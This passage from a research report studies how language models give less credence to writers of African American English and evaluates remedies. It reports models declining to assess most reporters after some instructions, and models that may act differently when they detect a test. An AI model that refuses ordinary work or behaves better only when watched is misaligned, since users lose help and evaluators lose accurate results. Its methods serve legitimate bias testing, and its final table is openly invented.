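A model that detects a test may answer more carefully than it would for an ordinary user. This matters most when a test finds no bias, because the model may still be biased when it doesn't detect a test. Dialect tests are easy to detect if they show the standard and dialect versions of a tenant's complaint together, mention race or fairness, or require the model to rate the tenant's reliability from 0 to 1.

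Sending each version in a separate conversation removes the most obvious clue that the model is being tested. The tester can also hide the measurement in an ordinary task, such as asking the model to sort a landlord's inbox by urgency, with one test complaint among 20 routine messages. The ranking then shows how seriously the model treats the complaint, though urgency is a less direct measure of belief than a stated credence. Using both measures on the same complaints would show whether the model behaves differently when the test is obvious.

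Some models write out their reasoning, and a tester can search it for remarks about being tested. Removing the runs that contain such remarks would create the same problem as removing misread pairs, because AAE complaints may prompt them more often than SAE complaints. It is safer to tell the model in a random half of the conversations that it is being evaluated. If the gap between AAE and SAE is smaller in that half, the model's awareness of a test affects the result, and the gap in the other half is the better estimate of how it treats real tenants.

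## Reducing the difference and checking the result

A developer who finds that a model gives AAE writers less credence can change the model's training data, its instructions, or the form in which it receives messages. Researchers have tried all three but have rarely measured the effect on credence. Most of their results concern racial descriptions, trait ratings or the dialect of replies, so a developer would still have to test whether a remedy makes the model more willing to believe a tenant who writes in AAE.

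### Filters on the training text

Before training, developers run filters that score each web page they have collected for language, toxicity or quality, and they discard the pages with low scores. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such filters in *Data Caricatures*. They used Blodgett's statistical model to pick web pages that scored at least 0.8 for AAE and an equal number that scored as high for the English of white neighborhoods. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to discard the AAE pages.

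A cruder filter is a list of banned words. C4, a widely used collection of web pages, excludes any page that contains a word on such a list. According to Deas and colleagues, the list removed about 8 percent of all pages but 37 percent of those labeled AAE.

The labels are a weak point, however. Three native speakers of AAE read a sample of the C4 pages labeled AAE and found features of the dialect in 45 percent of those that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those that scored above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. If the pages in the filter test were similar, most of them weren't in AAE, and filters should discard lists of search terms. Running the 16 filters on matched pairs would show much more clearly whether they penalize the dialect.

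Switching the filters off wouldn't be a good remedy anyway. Even among the C4 pages that passed the banned-word list and contained AAE features, the native speakers judged that 51 percent were probably not written by an AAE speaker. Some were machine-written, and others were advertisements with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below." Deas and colleagues recommend choosing sources with the help of AAE speakers instead. Most filters favored transcripts of real AAE conversations over tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

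The researchers in this study did not train a model on the improved text, so its effect on credence is unknown. Training on more genuine AAE should reduce misreading. It may do less to reduce prejudice, since Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE better but also linked it more strongly with old stereotypes.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models are another place to intervene, because their scores shape how a chatbot answers. Mire and colleagues measured how often 17 reward models gave the better of two answers the higher score, across 1,843 prompts. Converting the prompts and answers into AAE made all 17 less accurate, by about 4 percentage points on average, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one model, the higher score went to a refusal when the SAE prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but to an answer that supplied a number when the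 AAE prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

Part of the loss may come from the conversion, which garbled some answers. The test also differs from an ordinary chat, where a user writes in AAE and the model chooses between replies in SAE. A developer should therefore convert only the prompt and check whether the reward model still picks the better answer. In Yang's test with a fixed answer, the favored dialect depended on the subject, which suggests that the result could go either way.

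If accuracy does fall, the obvious remedy is to add AAE prompts to the preference data, the pairs of answers used to teach models what people prefer. These data now contain few such prompts. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched two open collections of preference data for features of several dialects and found them in less than 1 percent of prompts. The true share is probably lower, because the software used tends to overcount.

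### Instructions

Changing an instruction takes much less work than retraining a model. Arnold and colleagues tried two instructions in the urn game, where a model decides how far to trust a stranger's report. The first was a warning about the reporters: "Their reports are not always accurate." The warning was true because one report in five was false. A sensible response would have been to trust every reporter slightly less.

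| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, Black reporters (%) | 34 | 72 |
| Declined, white reporters (%) | 13 | 37 |
| Reliability if assessed, all reporters | 0.83 | 0.77 |

With the warning, the model rated the reporters it assessed as slightly less reliable, but it declined to assess many more reporters, and the racial gap in declined sessions grew from 21 points to 35. If the figure of 0.77 applies to both groups, the overall reliability with the warning was about 0.58 for Black reporters and 0.67 for white reporters. This difference of 0.09 is about twice the difference without the warning.

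The second instruction told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the person like any other participant. The model then declined between 63 and 93 percent of reporters in every group, including those with no description. An instruction like this can narrow a gap between groups, but only by making the model decline most reporters.

Neither instruction mentioned dialect. An instruction to ignore how a user writes might have the same effect, and a model that took it literally would also misread habitual *be*. Kondapally and colleagues asked models to rate AAE and SAE tweets fairly. This reduced the differences when the models rated two tweets side by side, and for several traits when they rated one at a time. But the results depended on the wording of the request and varied from run to run, so a developer would have to test the exact instruction they plan to use.

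### Feedback about who was right

Arnold and colleagues had more success when they let the model find out whether each report was true. They extended the game to twelve rounds with the same reporter and scored the reliability the model stated, q, in each round:

score = 1 − (q − truth)²

Truth is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. An output of 0.8 scores 0.96 for a true report and 0.36 for a false one, which averages 0.84 when 80 percent of reports are true. An output of 0.5 always scores 0.75. The rule therefore rewards a model for outputting the reporter's actual reliability, provided the model can determine it.

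When the researchers announced the scoring but never revealed the truth, three of the five models tested got worse. Luna declined 97 to 100 percent of reporters in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds, perhaps because 0.5 is the safe choice when a player knows nothing about the reporter. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved, declining far fewer reporters than it had without scoring, and Claude Opus 5 behaved as before.

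When the researchers also revealed each chip after the round, Luna's average q rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76. Its estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary true report and one imaginary false report to the record. A reporter who has been right nine times out of eleven gets (9 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 0.77. The rule does not use race, and reporters with identical records got nearly identical estimates. Over the last four rounds, the average difference between Black and white reporters was below 0.02 in at least four of the five configurations tested.

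The models started with different levels of trust before reaching equality. Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 at first declined 80 to 100 percent of all reporters, then learned to trust them. Claude Opus 5 at first trusted the Black reporter more (0.90 against 0.82), then lowered its trust in both reporters as false reports came in.

This is the most convincing remedy for unequal trust, but it is hard to use outside the game. A tenant usually reports a broken heater once. If the model starts by declining to trust anyone, it will disregard that report, even if it would have treated a twelfth one fairly. The feedback also has to be reliable, which rules out the records of an agency that seldom investigates complaints written in AAE. An office that inspects a random sample of complaints could give a model much better feedback.

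### Training a model to give equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of each matched tweet the same rating. As the correct answer for both, they used the rating the model had given the SAE version when it was shown alone. They trained on 80 percent of the 2,019 pairs and kept 10 percent, about 200 pairs, for the final test.

When the model rated tweets one at a time, Cohen's *d* fell for half of the 12 traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which traits those were. When the model rated the tweets side by side, *d* fell for four traits and rose for the other eight, including intelligence and politeness. Training in one setting didn't carry over to the other, which matters to anyone who uses a model to rank applicants.

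Some of the increases may be less alarming than they look, because *d* can rise while the difference in ratings falls. If the average difference is 0.30 points and the standard deviation is 0.60, *d* is 0.5. If training then cuts the average difference to 0.20 and the standard deviation to 0.25, *d* rises to 0.8. A developer should compare the average differences before concluding that training made the bias worse.

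Kondapally and colleagues used the SAE ratings as the target because they were less negative, and they say they don't regard SAE as the norm. That target is reasonable for a trait such as laziness, since a tweet's dialect is no evidence of it. For credence, though, the model's credence in the SAE version may itself be too high or too low, so the truth would be a better target. The developer would train the model on matched reports that have been checked for accuracy, and reward high credence in the true ones and low credence in the false ones, whatever the dialect. This would serve both the matched-pair standard and the reliability standard.

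### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used it on six open-weight models that tended to continue AAE text in SAE. A model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a list of numbers. The researchers ran 7,000 AAE tweets and their SAE translations through each model and subtracted the SAE numbers from the AAE ones. The average difference gave a direction from SAE toward AAE in each layer.

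To choose which layers to adjust, they next scrambled the model's representation of the AAE features in a sentence, then restored one layer at a time and measured how much each restoration moved the model back toward an AAE continuation. They chose the four layers with the largest effect and added a small multiple of the direction to each while the model was running.

Before steering, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation of AAE text over the SAE one 39 percent of the time. Steering raised this to 58 percent, while additional training raised it to 45 percent. Across the six models, steering produced gains of 18 to 24 points. The models' choices on SAE text changed by 3 points or less, and their scores on general knowledge and math tests changed little, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting SAE text.

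A model that is steered to write AAE more willingly may still judge AAE writers unfairly. The most relevant result is that steering also made the models more consistent when they labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Phi-4 gave the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same label 86 percent of the time, up from 74 percent. But because the steering direction points toward AAE, steering might raise agreement by making the model treat SAE tweets more like AAE ones. If the model linked AAE with unreliable people, the gap in credence would then close because SAE writers had lost credence. To rule this out, a tester should check whether credence rose for AAE writers or fell for SAE writers.

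### Rewriting the message into SAE

A developer can also put a translator in front of the model, so that the model receives *My heater often cuts off* instead of *My heater be cutting off*. This guards against misreading and prejudice, but the answer then depends on an accurate translation. If the translator turns *be cutting off* into *is cutting off*, the model will judge a claim the tenant never made, and its answer won't show the mistake.

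The main objection to rewriting is that it erases the user's voice. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that systems that translate AAE before it reaches the model remove the dialect and leave the bias in place. The paper also cites research in which Black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their dialect.

How serious the objection is depends on who reads the translation. If a chatbot translates a question about a heater only to answer it, the user's original words remain in the conversation. If a housing office stores only the translation, an official or a judge will later read words the tenant didn't choose, possibly as evidence. The tenant may also have written in AAE for emphasis or to sound like themselves. An office that translates complaints should at least keep the original beside the translation and let the tenant correct it.

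Even then, rewriting works only where the translator runs. The same model would still judge AAE in a pasted email or a recorded phone call. Rewriting is a sensible stopgap for a developer who can't change the model, but it isn't evidence that the model has improved.

### Which dialect to answer in

Many AAE speakers don't want a model to answer them in AAE, though doing so might seem respectful. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) showed two short videos to 498 Black Americans who knew AAE. The participants then answered hard questions about the videos, such as what color a woman's watch was, with suggestions from an assistant that used SAE for one video and AAE for the other. They could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

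The roughly 400 people who recognized the AAE assistant's dialect accepted slightly more suggestions from the SAE assistant (*d* = 0.12), trusted it more (0.19), and found it less frustrating (0.21). They preferred it by a wider margin (0.44) when asked to choose between the two. Many said the SAE assistant was easier to understand or more professional. Some enjoyed the AAE assistant, including one person who said its answers "felt more like me talking", while others thought it sounded like a joke or objected to software imitating Black speech.

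The suggestions were prewritten, and GPT-4 had translated them into AAE. The researchers kept only phrases that at least four of five reviewers recognized as AAE, which may have favored the heaviest dialect, and participants might have preferred a lighter imitation. How suitable AAE seems also depends on the situation. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans about seven situations. Most wanted either SAE or the option to switch. They favored SAE for email, but were more willing to let a model detect and match their dialect in text messages. A separate group of 228 Black Americans rated AAE written by language models as no less authentic than transcripts of Black speakers, and did not find it mocking.

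Training a model to match its users is also harder than it sounds. Kou and colleagues first gave a small open model pairs of replies in which the preferred one was always in dialect. It then began to use dialect with people who had written in SAE, inserting about one feature every 175 words. Next they used a more balanced set with three kinds of preference:

- for a user who writes in dialect, a reply that matches the user over a standard reply
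- for the same user, a reply that matches over one that exaggerates the dialect
- for a user who writes in SAE, a standard reply over one in dialect

The method almost eliminated the unwanted dialect and made replies match users' dialects more often, but it met only two of the five goals the researchers had set in advance. The model used AAE features at about a sixth of the user's rate, and it still used some dialect when asked explicitly for standard English. In a larger model, the improvement was too small to meet even the first goal.

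On this evidence, the best default is to answer in SAE and let users choose another dialect. All 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested preferred answers in SAE when the prompt was in AAE, but many AAE speakers prefer them too, so the preference alone doesn't prove harm. It would still be a fault if a reward model misjudged which answer was better, whatever the dialect. AAE speakers who want answers in SAE still want the model to believe what they report in AAE.

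However, training can treat language varieties unequally even when a model's replies are identical. Kou and colleagues examined ten families of open models before and after preference training. They measured how much the training changed the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety, relative to a standard reply. After they adjusted for how probable each reply was before training, the training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten families. The average difference was small, about 2 percent in the probability of each token, and it compares matching spelling with matching grammar. The difference did not appear in the replies, which were nearly always in standard English. Someone checking a remedy for disbelief should likewise record probabilities as well as final answers.

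### A before-and-after check

The urn game with reports in AAE and SAE is a convenient way to check any of these remedies because the tester decides how many of the reports are true. A housing office could instead use old complaints that an inspector has confirmed or refuted, as long as the inspector visited AAE and SAE writers equally often. The check has five steps.

1. Write 400 matched pairs of short reports, about dice and cards as well as chips so that the wording varies, and have fluent speakers approve the AAE. Make 80 percent of the reports true in each dialect.
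2. Use 100 pairs to develop the remedy, and don't look at the results for the other 300 until it is final.
3. Run the 300 pairs through the original model five times, sending each report in a separate conversation. Do the same with the remedy in place, in the same week and with the same settings, in case the company updates the model.
4. Record the reliability the model assigns to each reporter, and count answers of exactly 0.5 and refusals separately. Then ask what the reporter said, to catch misreadings.
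5. For each dialect, compare the figures before and after the remedy.

If the gap for a single pair varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points, five runs of 300 pairs before the remedy and five after it give a standard error of about 0.7 points for the change in the gap. The tester could then detect a 2-point change fairly reliably. The error will be larger if the remedy helps some pairs much more than others.

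The table shows invented results for an original model and three remedies. Each declined report counts as 0.5 toward overall reliability, whose correct value is 0.80.

| | Declined, SAE (%) | Declined, AAE (%) | If assessed, SAE | If assessed, AAE | Overall, SAE | Overall, AAE | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| First remedy | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
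| Second remedy | 80 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Third remedy | 0 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Only the first remedy works. The second cuts the gap from 0.10 to 0.02, but the model now ignores most reports and still gives less credence to the AAE writers it assesses. With the third, the model gives both groups equal credence when it assesses them, but the overall gap grows because the model now declines to assess AAE writers it would previously have distrusted. A tester who discarded the declined reports would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone. A remedy can also overcorrect. If the overall figure for AAE rises to 0.95, the model gives AAE writers more credence than their record warrants and will accept too many of their false reports.

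Bias can also move somewhere the urn game doesn't reach. The tester should therefore repeat a smaller version of the check in a few other places:

- with the two reports side by side, where Kondapally and colleagues' training was unreliable
- in a dialect that the developer didn't use to build the remedy
- with requests that could seem suspicious, such as the one about the grandmother's back door, counting warnings as well as refusals
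- with questions that have known answers, to see whether either group now gets worse help

If a gap appears in one of these places, the tester should check whether the original model also has it there before attributing it to the remedy.
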